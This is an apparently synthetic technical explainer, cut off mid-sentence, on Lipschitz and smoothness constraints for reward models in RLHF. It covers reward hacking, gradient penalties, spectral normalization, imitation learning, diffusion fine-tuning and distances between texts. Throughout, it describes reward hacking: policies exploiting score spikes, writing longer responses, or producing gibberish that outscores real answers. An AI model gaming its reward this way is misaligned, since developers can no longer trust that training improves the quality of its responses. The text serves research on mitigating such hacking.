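# Lipschitz and smoothness constraints on reward models that score text

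## Reward models, reward hacking and what a Lipschitz constraint says

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage in the training of chat assistants. People compare pairs of responses, and developers fit the reward model to those comparisons, then train a language model to produce responses that score highly. The language model trained in this last step is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions.

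A reward model's score is a stand-in for quality, and during long training against it, the score tends to keep rising while the responses stop improving or get worse. Researchers call this reward hacking or over-optimization. Some proposed remedies constrain the reward model so that a small change in the text cannot produce a large change in the score. The tools for this were developed for images and other continuous inputs, where a small change is easy to define. They are harder to apply to text because it consists of discrete symbols.

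### From comparisons to scores

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector for each token, the token embedding, and passes these vectors through the layers of a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. The last layer leaves one vector, the hidden state, at every position in the text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual way to turn such a network into a reward model: take the hidden state at the final token and put a small linear layer, the head, on top of it. For a prompt x and a response y the score is

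r(x, y) = w·h(x, y) + b

where h is the hidden state, w a vector of weights and b a constant.

The training data are pairs in which a person chose one response and rejected the other. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability that a judge prefers response 1 to response 2:

P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

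Developers then minimize the Bradley-Terry loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the choice people made:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it. It is about 0.31 when the chosen response leads by 1 point and about 0.03 when it leads by 3.6, and it keeps falling as the gap widens but never reaches zero. Even if the chosen and rejected responses differ by only a few words, training pushes their scores apart, and nothing in the formula limits how steeply the score can change between them. Lambert notes that most reward models have no regularization (an extra term that discourages extreme solutions) beyond this loss.

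### From scores to a policy

To train the policy, developers draw several responses to the same prompt and score each one. A response's advantage is its score minus the average score of the group. One policy-gradient step then changes the policy's weights φ by

φ ← φ + η · Σⱼ Aⱼ ∇ log π(yⱼ | x)

where η is a small step size, Aⱼ the advantage of response j and π(yⱼ | x) the probability that the policy gives to it. Taken alone, each term raises the probability of its response if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore treat the sign of the advantage as the thing a reward model has to get right.

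An invented example shows the effect of a single bad score. Four responses explain why the sky is blue. Response A is vague, and response B is the same text with a stray bracket at the end. The reward model gives A 1.2 and B 4.8, for no good reason. The last two columns show what the scores and advantages would be if B had also scored 1.2.

| Response | Score | Advantage | Score, no error | Advantage, no error |
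|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: vague | 1.2 | −1.4 | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| B: A plus a stray bracket | 4.8 | +2.2 | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| C: clear and correct | 2.4 | −0.2 | 2.4 | +0.7 |
| D: correct but clumsy | 2.0 | −0.6 | 2.0 | +0.3 |

The error on B raises the group average from 1.7 to 2.6, which also flips the signs for C and D. The update now pushes the policy away from both correct answers. A and B share all their wording up to the bracket, so on that wording the two pushes partly cancel, leaving +0.8 in favor of the vague answer. Where the texts diverge, both terms push towards writing the bracket and away from stopping. B is an example of what this literature calls a score spike, a small region of inputs that score far higher than similar inputs without being any better.

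Developers usually add a brake. They subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference model, most often the policy as it was before this stage, and maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution. The KL term is the expected value of log(π/π_ref), so both terms are averages over the policy's own responses. Dividing by β and regrouping turns the objective into minus the KL divergence between π and one particular distribution, plus a constant. The maximum is where that divergence is zero:

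π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

with Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The exponential makes spikes expensive. In the example the optimal policy multiplies the odds of B against A by exp(3.6/β), which is about 37 for β = 1 and about 1,300 for β = 0.5. Rare responses are not safe either. Suppose that the reference model writes a certain response once in a million times, that this response scores 5 points above the ordinary ones, and that β is 0.25. The factor is then about 485 million, and the optimal policy produces the response more than 99 percent of the time. A test set of ordinary responses would almost certainly not have contained it, so high accuracy on such a set offers little protection.

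Actual training need not reach this optimum, since it can reinforce only responses that it has sampled, but it does search for high-scoring ones. Each step reinforces the odd responses that score best, so the next batch contains more of them and more variations on them. In this sense a policy behaves like an adaptive attacker, who works by trial and error, keeping what succeeds and varying it, though the policy needs no intention to attack. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on a reward model's scores alone and got gibberish that outscored reference answers, although random strings of tokens scored low.

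Researchers usually measure the damage from reward hacking with a second reward model that the policy never trains on. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the best-known plot of this in 2023. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the horizontal axis as the KL divergence from the starting policy and the vertical axis as the scores from the reward model used in training and the held-out reference model. The gap between the two curves is the amount of over-optimization. The plot is reliable only if the reference model is a fair substitute for human judgment, and it would not reveal a hack that raises both scores without improving the text.

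Developers can also co-train the reward model with the policy, alternating updates between the two so that the scores can adjust to what the policy now writes. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), another survey, gives Cooper as an example and credits it with avoiding the brittleness of a fixed reward.

### What a Lipschitz constraint limits

A function f is Lipschitz continuous with constant K if, for all inputs u and v,

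|f(u) − f(v)| ≤ K · ‖u − v‖

The Lipschitz constant is the smallest K for which this holds, which is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. A local Lipschitz constant is the same quantity with u and v restricted to some region, such as the neighborhood of one response. The global constant of a large network can be huge because of inputs that never occur, so the local constant often describes behavior in use better.

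*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), gives two facts that help limit a network's Lipschitz constant during training. First, on a convex domain (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), a differentiable function's Lipschitz constant equals the largest norm of its gradient, so a gradient penalty, a loss term that keeps the gradient small, also keeps the constant small. Second, when one function feeds into another, the constant of the whole is at most the product of their constants, which is the idea behind spectral normalization, a method that limits a network one weight matrix at a time. For the usual reward model, this bound is ‖w‖ times the constant of the transformer underneath, so limiting the head alone still lets the transformer place A and B far apart in hidden space.

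Suppose A and B are 0.5 apart under the designer's chosen distance measure. The score gap of 3.6 then implies a Lipschitz constant of at least 7.2. A reward model with a constant of 1 could score them at most 0.5 apart. Choosing a distance measure for text is hard, and a later section covers this choice.

Machine learning papers also use "smooth" in a narrower technical sense. A function is β-smooth if its gradient changes at a limited rate:

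‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖ ≤ β · ‖u − v‖

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) uses β both for this constant and for the strength of the KL penalty, which is unrelated. Bounding either β or the Lipschitz constant does not bound the other. The line f(t) = 100t is perfectly smooth in this sense because its gradient never changes, but its Lipschitz constant is 100. The ripple f(t) = sin(100t)/100 has a Lipschitz constant of only 1, but its gradient swings between −1 and 1 over a very short distance.

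Another source of confusion is which input changes. The inequalities above apply to any input, and researchers have applied them in three places.

One can change the text or its embeddings and measure how much the score changes. Gradient penalties, spectral normalization and training on perturbed embeddings aim to limit that change, and this is the setting that directly addresses the pair A and B.

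Ono and colleagues instead keep the text fixed and compute how far the weights w of the reward model's head would have to move before a response's advantage changed sign. This equals the size of the advantage divided by the distance between the response's hidden state and the group's average hidden state. They give less weight in the policy update to responses whose sign flips easily. In the invented example, if all four hidden states were equally far from their average, C's sign would flip under a weight change eleven times smaller than the one needed to flip B's. The method would then reduce the weight of the update on C, which is wrong, and barely change the update on B. B would look fragile only if its hidden state were also far from the others.

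The third option is to move the policy's weights. Ackermann and colleagues call a maximum of the expected score flat if no move of the weights within a certain distance lowers the expected score by more than a small amount. Flatness is a property of the policy and the reward model together, and it does not guarantee that any particular pair of texts has similar scores. They derive a link between flatness and similarity of scores, but they assume that the policy's output is a continuous quantity with Gaussian noise, which they point out is not true of a language model.

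### The hypothesis under test

The case for constraining reward models has two parts: that reward hacks sit on score spikes, and that a smoothness constraint removes the spikes.

If true quality never changes by more than L per unit of distance, then two responses at distance δ differ in quality by at most Lδ, and a reward model whose scores for them differ by more must be wrong about at least one. Ackermann and colleagues build on this and argue that reward hacking often corresponds to sharp maxima of the score. But a reward model can also be wrong where its score changes gradually. Lambert's examples of over-optimization include responses that repeat rare tokens because of some quirk in the reward model's training, and responses that are merely long and confident in tone. The rare tokens look like a spike in the score. A preference for length is more like a gentle slope, because each extra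 sentence adds a little to the score and no two neighboring texts differ by much. Even if the reward model has a low Lipschitz constant, a policy can keep raising its score by writing longer responses.

Some evidence suggests that policies also exploit plateaus. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) examined process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning, and found "flat, exploitable plateaus" in their scores. Policies trained on these models reached near-perfect scores while their accuracy stagnated. The finding may not carry over to the usual reward model, which gives one score per response, but it is a reason not to assume that reward hacking exploits only sharp spikes. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that a preference for flat maxima could steer a policy into a region where the reward is flat but wrong, though they did not see this in their own experiments.

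The policy can exploit a spike in the reward during training only if the spike is wide enough, or has enough of a slope leading up to it, for the policy to find it by sampling. A constraint that removes only the narrowest spikes might therefore improve measured robustness to deliberate attack but change little in policy training.

A Lipschitz constraint may not remove a spike, because it limits the gap between the scores of A and B but doesn't determine which score moves. With a constant of 1 and a distance of 0.5, the reward model could lower B to 1.7, and C and D would get positive advantages again. It could instead widen the spike by raising A to 4.3, which would give both vague answers positive advantages and both correct ones negative advantages. Which of these happens depends on the training data and the rest of the loss.

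Shrinking the scores also doesn't help by itself. Halving every score halves the Lipschitz constant, but the optimal policy depends only on r/β, so a developer who also halves β gets the same policy. The steepness of the score between near-identical texts matters relative to how far the score separates good responses from bad ones. True quality can also change sharply between near-identical texts. One wrong digit ruins a correct calculation, and a reward model that must score both versions alike can't distinguish the right one from the wrong one.

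Finally, most of these methods enforce the limit only at or near the texts used in training. The policy moves away from those texts as it learns, which is when reward hacking gets worse. The limit may therefore not hold on the policy's new responses unless the developers keep updating the reward model on them.

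## Gradient penalties and spectral normalization on continuous inputs

Researchers developed gradient penalties and spectral normalization in 2017 and 2018 for generating images with generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator turns random noise into an image, and a discriminator scores images and learns to tell real ones from generated ones. The generator learns to raise the discriminator's score on its own images, so the discriminator acts as a reward model trained alongside it. Because pixel values are continuous, the generator can also follow the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, which a policy that samples discrete tokens cannot do directly.

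### The Wasserstein GAN and weight clipping

In the original GAN, the discriminator outputs the probability that an image is real. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato et al., 2018) explains that if real and generated images do not overlap, some discriminator separates them perfectly, its gradient with respect to the image is zero, and the generator stops learning.

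Arjovsky and colleagues proposed the Wasserstein GAN in 2017 to avoid this. Their generator minimizes the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of images, which is the least cost of moving one distribution onto the other, counting mass times distance moved. If all real images sat at one point and all generated images at another point 3 units away, the distance would be 3, and it would shrink steadily as the generator moved closer. A theorem called Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality rewrites the distance as a contest over scoring functions:

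W = max E[D(x)] − E[D(x̃)], over all 1-Lipschitz functions D

where x is a real image and x̃ a generated one. In the example, a 1-Lipschitz D can score the two points at most 3 apart, which is the distance. Without the limit, D could double its scores again and again and the maximum would be infinite. The Lipschitz limit is therefore part of the definition of the distance.

To enforce the Lipschitz constraint, Arjovsky and colleagues clipped every discriminator weight to a range from −c to c. This bounds the Lipschitz constant at a value that depends on c and on the architecture. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, found two faults in the method. In one experiment, they held the generator fixed at the real data plus Gaussian noise and trained discriminators to the optimum on toy datasets. With clipping, the discriminators learned very simple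 functions that missed much of the shape of the data, and the weights piled up at the two ends of the allowed range. In another, they trained 12-layer networks on a spiral-shaped toy dataset with c at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and in every case the gradient either grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer. They do not claim that these faults always occur. Miyato and colleagues add that clipping favors weight matrices with one dominant direction, so the discriminator relies on few features.

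### The gradient penalty

Gulrajani and colleagues replaced clipping with a term in the discriminator's loss:

loss = E[D(x̃)] − E[D(x)] + λ · E[(‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)²]

"Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs" adds a gradient penalty to the discriminator's loss. To compute it, the method draws a real image x, a generated image x̃ and a random number ε between 0 and 1, and blends the images into x̂ = εx + (1 − ε)x̃. It then takes the gradient of the discriminator's score with respect to x̂. The penalty is λ times the squared difference between the gradient's length and 1. With the paper's setting of λ = 10, a length of 0.5 or 1.5 adds 2.5 to the loss. A one-sided version would penalize only lengths above 1. The discriminator is updated five times for each update of the generator.

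The target of 1 and the blending both come from a proof about the best possible discriminator. Optimal transport pairs each generated point with a real one, and the best discriminator has a gradient of length 1 along the straight line between the two. The training algorithm pairs images at random, so it only approximates the lines in the proof, and Gulrajani and colleagues justify this by their experimental results. The proof applies only to the Wasserstein objective. For a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss, no comparable result establishes the right slope, so developers have to choose the target by experiment.

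To test the method, Gulrajani and colleagues drew 200 architectures at random from a set of variants and trained each on 32×32-pixel images, once with the penalty and once as an ordinary GAN. They counted a run as a success if its Inception score, an automatic rating of generated images, passed a threshold. At a threshold of 5, 147 architectures succeeded only with the penalized Wasserstein loss, 42 succeeded both ways, 11 failed both ways and none succeeded only as an ordinary GAN. At a threshold of 7, the count was 104 to 1, with 5 succeeding both ways and 90 failing both ways. These counts compare two whole training methods, so they can't isolate the penalty. A separate run on the CIFAR-10 image set, against clipping and with the same optimizer, does isolate it, and there the penalty converged faster and to a better score. For equal architectures, image quality was about the same as that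 of an ordinary GAN. The main gain was that more designs trained successfully. (They also trained a character-level text generator, which a later section covers.)

### Spectral normalization

A gradient penalty acts only at the points where training samples it. Miyato and colleagues wanted a limit that holds for every input, so they constrained the weights. The spectral norm σ(W) of a matrix W is the most by which W can lengthen a vector, and it equals the largest singular value. Spectral normalization replaces each weight matrix W by W/σ(W). The discriminator alternates such matrices with activation functions such as ReLU, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. By the product rule for composed functions, the whole network obeys

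Lip(D) ≤ σ(W₁) · σ(W₂) · … · σ(W_L)

and after normalization every factor on the right is 1.

Suppose the matrix W has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). Then WᵀW has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25) and eigenvalues 45 and 5, so the singular values of W are √45 ≈ 6.71 and √5 ≈ 2.24. W maps (1, 1) to (3, 9), which is 6.71 times as long, and (1, −1) to (3, −1), which is 2.24 times as long. Spectral normalization divides W by 6.71, which gives rows (0.447, 0) and (0.596, 0.745) and singular values 1 and 1/3. This shrinks both directions by the same factor, so the ratio of the singular values stays the same.

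Computing singular values exactly at every training step would be slow, so Miyato and colleagues estimate the largest by power iteration. The method starts with any vector v of length 1, multiplies it by W and then by Wᵀ, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. The length of Wv is the estimate of σ(W). From v = (1, 0), Wv is (3, 4), so the first estimate is 5. Multiplying (3, 4) by Wᵀ gives (25, 20), which rescales to (0.781, 0.625), and the second estimate is 6.67. The third is 6.708, which matches the true value to three decimals. The estimates converge quickly because each round multiplies the part of v along the strongest direction by 45 and the other part by only 5. In training, one round per update is enough, because the weights change little between updates and each round can start from the last vector. The estimate never exceeds the true value, so dividing W by it can leave a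 spectral norm slightly above 1.

The product bound can be much larger than the actual constant. Suppose the layer after W is the single row (3, −1)/√10, with no activation in between. Its spectral norm is 1, so the bound for the two layers is 6.71. But the row responds only to the output direction that W stretches least, so the actual constant of the pair is 2.24. After normalization, the bound is 1 and the actual constant is 1/3. A deep network can lose some slope this way at each layer and end up much flatter than the limit requires. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in Lipschitz limits, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) call the product of layer constants an overly pessimistic estimate for ordinary trained networks. They present spectral normalization as the first and most intuitive of a large family of methods. Many of the later methods use orthogonal matrices,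 whose singular values all equal 1, so that no layer shrinks its input. Miyato and colleagues had argued against using orthogonal matrices in 2018, because they erase the differences in strength between directions.

"Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks" compares the two methods. The gradient penalty depends on the generator's current output, which shifts during training, and in the paper's experiments a high learning rate could destabilize it. The penalty also needs an extra forward and backward pass, so it takes more computation than spectral normalization with one round of power iteration. In the reported results, spectral normalization produced images of equal or better quality than earlier stabilization methods. In convolutional layers, however, the paper normalizes a reshaped version of the weights, whose norm differs from that of the actual layer by a constant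 factor, so the limit of 1 does not hold exactly there.

Brau and colleagues explain that if a classifier's top class leads the next by a margin m and the scores have a known Lipschitz constant L under Euclidean distance, no change to the input smaller than m/(L√2) can alter the prediction. A wrong prediction also stays wrong throughout that neighborhood. The same holds for a reward model that ranks two responses in the wrong order.

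### Off-policy imitation learning

The image experiments judge a discriminator by the pictures its generator makes. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, tested the constraint on a learned reward, with an independent measure of success. In their setting a simulated robot learns to move like an expert from a few recordings, without access to the task's own reward. A discriminator D estimates the probability that a state and action came from the expert, and the policy receives the reward

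r(s, a) = −log(1 − D(s, a))

which rises as its behavior becomes harder to tell from the expert's. The method is off-policy, meaning that the policy also learns from stored experience that its earlier versions produced. A second network, the value function Q, estimates the sum of future rewards after each action. It learns partly from its own predictions about later states, a practice called bootstrapping, and the policy follows the gradient of Q.

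The experiments used six tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The easiest was balancing a double pendulum, with 11 state dimensions and 1 action dimension, and the hardest was controlling a humanoid, with 376 and 17. The policy learned from at most ten expert demonstrations, each subsampled to about 50 steps. Every variant ran with five random seeds for a fixed 12 or 48 hours and was scored by the task's true reward, which the policy never received in training. Few studies of reward hacking in language models measure outcomes this directly.

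| Constraint on the discriminator | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Barely any reward |
| Spectral normalization | Slightly better |
| Spectral normalization and label smoothing | Considerably better, far below the expert |
| Gradient penalty | Close to the expert |
| Gradient penalty and label smoothing | Hardly any further gain |

Label smoothing here means replacing the target of 1 for expert data with a random number between 0.7 and 1.2. The performance gap between runs with and without the gradient penalty was large on every task except the pendulum. A one-sided penalty, which penalizes the gradient only when its norm is too large, worked about as well as the two-sided one. Blondé and colleagues conclude from these results that, in their computational setting, a locally Lipschitz reward is necessary and sufficient for near-expert performance.

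One explanation for the failures is that the reward has sharp peaks. An overfitted discriminator gives high scores to the expert's recorded data and low scores to points right beside it. Because the value function learns from its own predictions, it reproduces these peaks instead of averaging them out, and the policy then overfits to the peaks in the value function.

They also give a proof that a smooth reward leads to a smooth value function. For deterministic environments and policies, they bound the value function's Lipschitz constant by δ/√(1 − γ²C), where δ is the reward's Lipschitz constant, γ is the discount that shrinks later rewards, and C measures how much the environment and the policy amplify a change from one step to the next. With δ = 1, C = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 7.1. But the proof assumes that the squared length of a sum of vectors is no larger than the sum of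 their squared lengths, which is false when the vectors point the same way. For example, if the state s never changes and the reward equals s, then δ and C are both 1, but the value is s + 0.99s + 0.99²s + … = 100s, which has a Lipschitz constant of 100. Using the ordinary triangle inequality instead fixes the proof but gives a looser bound. They are still right that if the dynamics amplify small changes, those changes compound over time, and the value function can be steep even where the reward is not.

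The penalty also limits the slope of D, while the policy's reward is −log(1 − D), whose slope equals the slope of D divided by (1 − D). If the slope of D is at most 1, the slope of the reward can reach 2 where D is 0.5 and 10 where D is 0.9, so the limit on the reward's slope is loosest where behavior looks most like the expert's. Blondé and colleagues see this as an advantage, since the reward is smoothest early in training, when D is low and the policy needs the most guidance.

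The results depend on the training method. When Blondé and colleagues repeated the ablation with on-policy training, where the policy learns only from fresh samples, the policy reached peak performance without the penalty. The penalty sped up learning on three tasks, including the humanoid, and slowed it on two. RLHF also usually uses fresh samples, and the policy-gradient update described earlier uses the scores directly, without bootstrapping, so the on-policy result is probably the better guide to RLHF. But unlike a frozen reward model, the discriminator in both versions keeps training on the policy's new behavior.

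Other evidence weakens the claim that a Lipschitz limit is necessary. Blondé and colleagues discuss a later study of more than 500,000 trained agents, which confirmed that Lipschitz constraints help but found that ordinary regularizers such as dropout and weight decay could often match them. Spectral normalization was among the best methods in that study but did little on its own in Blondé and colleagues' experiments. Because spectral normalization limits the slope for all inputs, this result is hard to reconcile with the claim that a Lipschitz limit is sufficient. How the limit is enforced, or some other part of the setup, must also matter.

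### Reward sharpness in diffusion models

Fine-tuning an image generator against a frozen reward model is closer to RLHF, and reward hacking occurs here too. A diffusion model makes an image by removing random noise in steps, guided by a text prompt. Developers can fine-tune it on a reward model that scores images for human preference, passing the gradient of the score back through the image into the generator's weights.

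Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, proposed that hacking happens where the reward is sharp, and measured sharpness by how far the score can drop within a small distance ρ of an image:

S = E[r(x) − min r(x + δ)], over all shifts δ shorter than ρ

Finding the exact minimum is expensive, so they take one step of length ρ straight down the gradient and record the drop:

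S ≈ E[r(x) − r(x − ρ∇r(x)/‖∇r(x)‖)]

For small ρ, this is about ρ times the average gradient length, so S measures nearly the same quantity that a gradient penalty limits.

Kim and Sim fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, on a reward model called HPSv2. During training they tracked the sharpness of HPSv2 and the scores from two preference models not used in training, PickScore and ImageReward. Sharpness had a strong negative correlation with both scores, −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. But the measurements come from successive moments in training, and anything else that changed steadily over that time would also correlate with sharpness. The correlations therefore do not show that sharpness caused the scores to fall. Kim and Sim also chose the one-step measure of sharpness over multi-step versions because it correlated best with quality, which probably makes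 the correlations look stronger than they otherwise would.

Their remedy leaves the reward model unchanged and alters how the generator uses it. At each training step they

1. generate an image and find the small shift in its pixels that lowers the score most,
2. find the small shift in the generator's weights that lowers the score most,
3. update the generator to raise the score with both shifts in place.

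To first order, the shifted image scores r(x) − ρ‖∇r(x)‖. The pixel shift therefore works like a gradient penalty on the policy's side, lowering the reward of images where r is steep. The weight shift favors flat regions of the generator's weight space, the kind of flatness that Ackermann and colleagues study for language models.

Kim and Sim added the remedy to four existing fine-tuning methods, which differ mainly in how many denoising steps the gradient passes through. The table gives the ImageReward scores from their ablation on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which scored −0.069 before fine-tuning.

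| Fine-tuning method | No remedy | Pixel shift | Weight shift | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT | 0.126 | 0.182 | 0.157 | 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 0.032 | 0.453 | 0.511 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 0.794 | 0.868 | 0.882 | 0.932 |
| DRTune | 0.842 | 0.878 | 0.853 | 0.903 |

Each shift helped in every case, and the two together helped most. For DRTune with both shifts, another table gives 1.452, but 0.903 is consistent with the text. PickScore improved less. For DRTune, it rose from 21.91 to 21.92 with both shifts and fell to 21.83 with either shift alone.

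AlignProp gained the most from the remedy and showed the clearest sign of hacking. Without the remedy, its training reward rose slightly from the original model's 23.57 to 24.93, while PickScore fell from 20.55 to 20.21. With the remedy, PickScore reached 21.53 and the training reward rose to 32.02. One would expect a smaller rise in the training reward if the remedy only prevented hacking. The large rise suggests that the unmodified run had also optimized poorly, and that some of the gain is unrelated to hacking. The remedy added little to ReFL and DRTune, which had improved on all three measures without it. The gains were also small on the larger Stable Diffusion 3. With the remedy, ImageReward rose from 1.162 to 1.212 for DRTune, and PickScore ended at 22.41, against 22.40 for the model before fine-tuning.

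The remedy did not consistently keep the fine-tuned model's images closer to the original model's either. Kim and Sim measured the difference with FID, a standard distance between sets of images. The remedy reduced the distance from 76 to 49 with ReFL but increased it from 89 to 93 with DRTune.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from other reward models, which may share errors with HPSv2. Kim and Sim chose the size of the shifts by comparing results on the test prompts, though the differences between sizes were small. They also ran a study with 17 human raters, which they consider too small for definitive conclusions.

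## What distance means between two texts

The image and robot experiments apply the constraint to inputs made of continuous numbers, where the distance between two inputs is the length of their difference. Texts have no such built-in distance, so a Lipschitz constraint on a reward model is well defined only after the designer chooses one. The constraint also helped image generators in two ways, only one of which carries over to a policy that writes text.

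### Usable gradients and limited score gaps

In a Wasserstein GAN, the Lipschitz constraint helps keep the discriminator's score from going flat around the generated images, so the generator has a gradient to follow. It also limits how much the scores of two similar images can differ.

Policy gradient training never uses the reward model's slope, because the reward model enters the update rule given earlier only through the advantage of each sampled response, which is a plain number. Two reward models that agree on every sampled response produce the same update, even if one varies smoothly between those responses and the other jumps. Scores do need to differ within a group, because equal scores give zero advantages and no update. But a limit on steepness doesn't ensure that they differ, since a constant score satisfies any such limit.

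Gulrajani and colleagues kept the gradient for text by having their character-level generator output a probability for every character at each position and pass these probabilities to the discriminator without choosing a character. In real text, one character at each position has probability 1 and the rest have 0, so real texts are the corners of a shape and the generator's outputs can fall anywhere inside it. An ordinary discriminator might quickly learn to reject everything that isn't a corner, and its gradient would then be meaningless. A Lipschitz discriminator has to slope steadily from the interior towards the real texts. Other text GANs of the time typically sampled discrete symbols and estimated the gradient from the scores, as policy-gradient training in RLHF does.

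The success of gradient penalties in image GANs is weaker evidence for using them in RLHF than it looks, because some of the benefit probably came through the gradient used to train the generator. The same caution applies to the off-policy robot experiments of Blondé and colleagues, where the policy followed the gradient of a learned value function. The penalty can help a text policy only by limiting score gaps.

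### Slopes at a token and jumps between tokens

Penalizing the gradient of the score at the token embeddings of the training texts can fail completely to limit score gaps. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, with embeddings at 0 and 1 on a line. The score is 0 for every input up to 0.4, rises in a straight line to 5 at 0.6, and stays at 5 from there on. The gradient is zero at both tokens, so a penalty on large gradients is zero too, yet swapping one token for the other changes the score by 5. A penalty that pushes the gradient towards 1 does no better, because the score can have a slope of 1 close to each token and still differ by 5 between them.

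This doesn't contradict the rule that a function's Lipschitz constant equals its largest gradient norm, because that rule requires a convex domain, and two isolated points don't form one. The steep stretch has a slope of 25, but no text lies on it. Stored images are discrete too, usually with 256 brightness levels per color, but neighboring levels are so close that the slope at one is a good guide to the score at the next. Tokens can be far enough apart that the score changes sharply between them, even if the slope is small at both.

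The penalty from the Wasserstein GAN, which measures the gradient at random blends of two inputs, does penalize the cliff. With a blend drawn evenly between 0 and 1, one draw in five lands on the steep stretch, where the penalty is (25 − 1)² = 576. Counting only slopes above 1, the average over all draws is about 115. A gentler curve would lower this average, but not below (5 − 1)² = 16, because the average slope between the two tokens is 5 whatever the shape of the curve. To go lower, the reward model has to bring the two scores closer together. If people prefer token 1 to token 0, and training adds the penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss with λ = 10, the total is smallest when the scores are only about 1.01 apart.

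A drawback is that the penalty shapes the score at inputs that no text produces. The generator of Gulrajani and colleagues did produce such inputs, because it emitted mixtures of characters, but a policy that samples whole tokens never does. The reward model therefore gives up some flexibility to behave well on inputs it will never have to score. The penalty also covers few inputs. For example, a penalty on the line between a chosen and a rejected response doesn't directly limit how much the score changes when a stray bracket is added to the chosen response. Blending also needs texts of equal length, so the shorter one must be padded with filler tokens at the end.

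*Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) explains why covering the whole region between tokens, instead of a few lines through it, fails for text. If one character of a sentence can be replaced at any position, the smallest box around the embeddings of all the resulting versions must allow any character at every position. The box therefore contains every possible sentence of that length, and a guarantee that held throughout it would force the same prediction on all of them.

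### Distance between embeddings

Even if a reward model obeyed the limit everywhere in embedding space, how much its score could change between two texts would depend on how distance is measured. The usual method is to join each text's token embeddings end to end into one long vector and take the Euclidean distance between the two vectors, which is the square root of the summed squared distances at each position.

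Suppose the Lipschitz constant is 1 and any two different tokens, including the padding token, lie 0.8 apart. Replacing 16 tokens moves the text by √16 × 0.8 = 3.2, so the score can rise by at most 3.2. Inserting one token at the start of a 200-token response pushes every later token back one place. If no two neighboring tokens are the same, about 200 positions now hold a different token, and the distance is √200 × 0.8, or about 11.3. The table compares these distances with the number of token edits.

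| Change to a 200-token response | Embedding distance | Token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Add one token at the end | 0.8 | 1 |
| Replace 16 tokens | 3.2 | 16 |
| Add one token at the start | 11.3 | 1 |
| Replace all 200 tokens | 11.3 | 200 |

In the invented example from the first section, a stray bracket at the end of response B raised its score by 3.6. Under this distance, the constraint would limit that increase to 0.8, removing most of the spike. If the bracket were at the start of the response, the limit would be 11.3 and the spike could stay, because in this example adding one token at the start moves the text as far as replacing all of it.

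The Lipschitz constant also depends on the scale of the embeddings. If a developer multiplies all the embeddings by 10 and divides by 10 in the next layer, every text keeps its score, but the Lipschitz constant with respect to the embeddings falls to a tenth of its value. A limit of 1 is therefore meaningful only if training fixes how large the embeddings may be.

### Counting edits

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, handles insertions better because one inserted symbol counts as one edit wherever it goes. Luo and colleagues point out that it is a metric, meaning that it is never negative, is zero only for identical texts, is the same in both directions, and is never greater than the sum of the distances from each text to a third. This is enough to define a Lipschitz constant, because the definition Brau and colleagues give works for any space with a distance.

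Edit distance also avoids the plateau problem. A sequence of single edits connects any two texts, and every intermediate step is itself a text, though perhaps an odd one. So a reward model has Lipschitz constant K in edit distance exactly when no single edit changes its score by more than K. But edits have no gradient, and a text has a great many neighbors. In the AG-News dataset, a collection of short news items sorted by topic, Abad Rocamora and colleagues counted up to 85,686 texts within one character edit of a single item. Checking all of them took about 29 seconds per item for one of their small classifiers, and checking all pairs of edits was infeasible.

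### LipsLev

Abad Rocamora and colleagues developed LipsLev, which replaces the search with a bound computed from the weights. Their classifier gives each character an embedding and slides filters, which are small windows of weights, along the text. It then sums each filter's outputs over all positions and turns the sums into one score per class.

To pass a limit through the layers, they need a distance between sequences of vectors, because the output of a filter is no longer text. They use the ERP distance, which is the cost of the cheapest way to line up two sequences. Matching two vectors costs the length of their difference, and leaving a vector unmatched costs its own length. Inserting a symbol then costs only the length of the inserted vector, since everything after it can line up with its old partner. For a classifier with one filter layer, their theorem says that a single character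 edit changes the margin between two classes by at most

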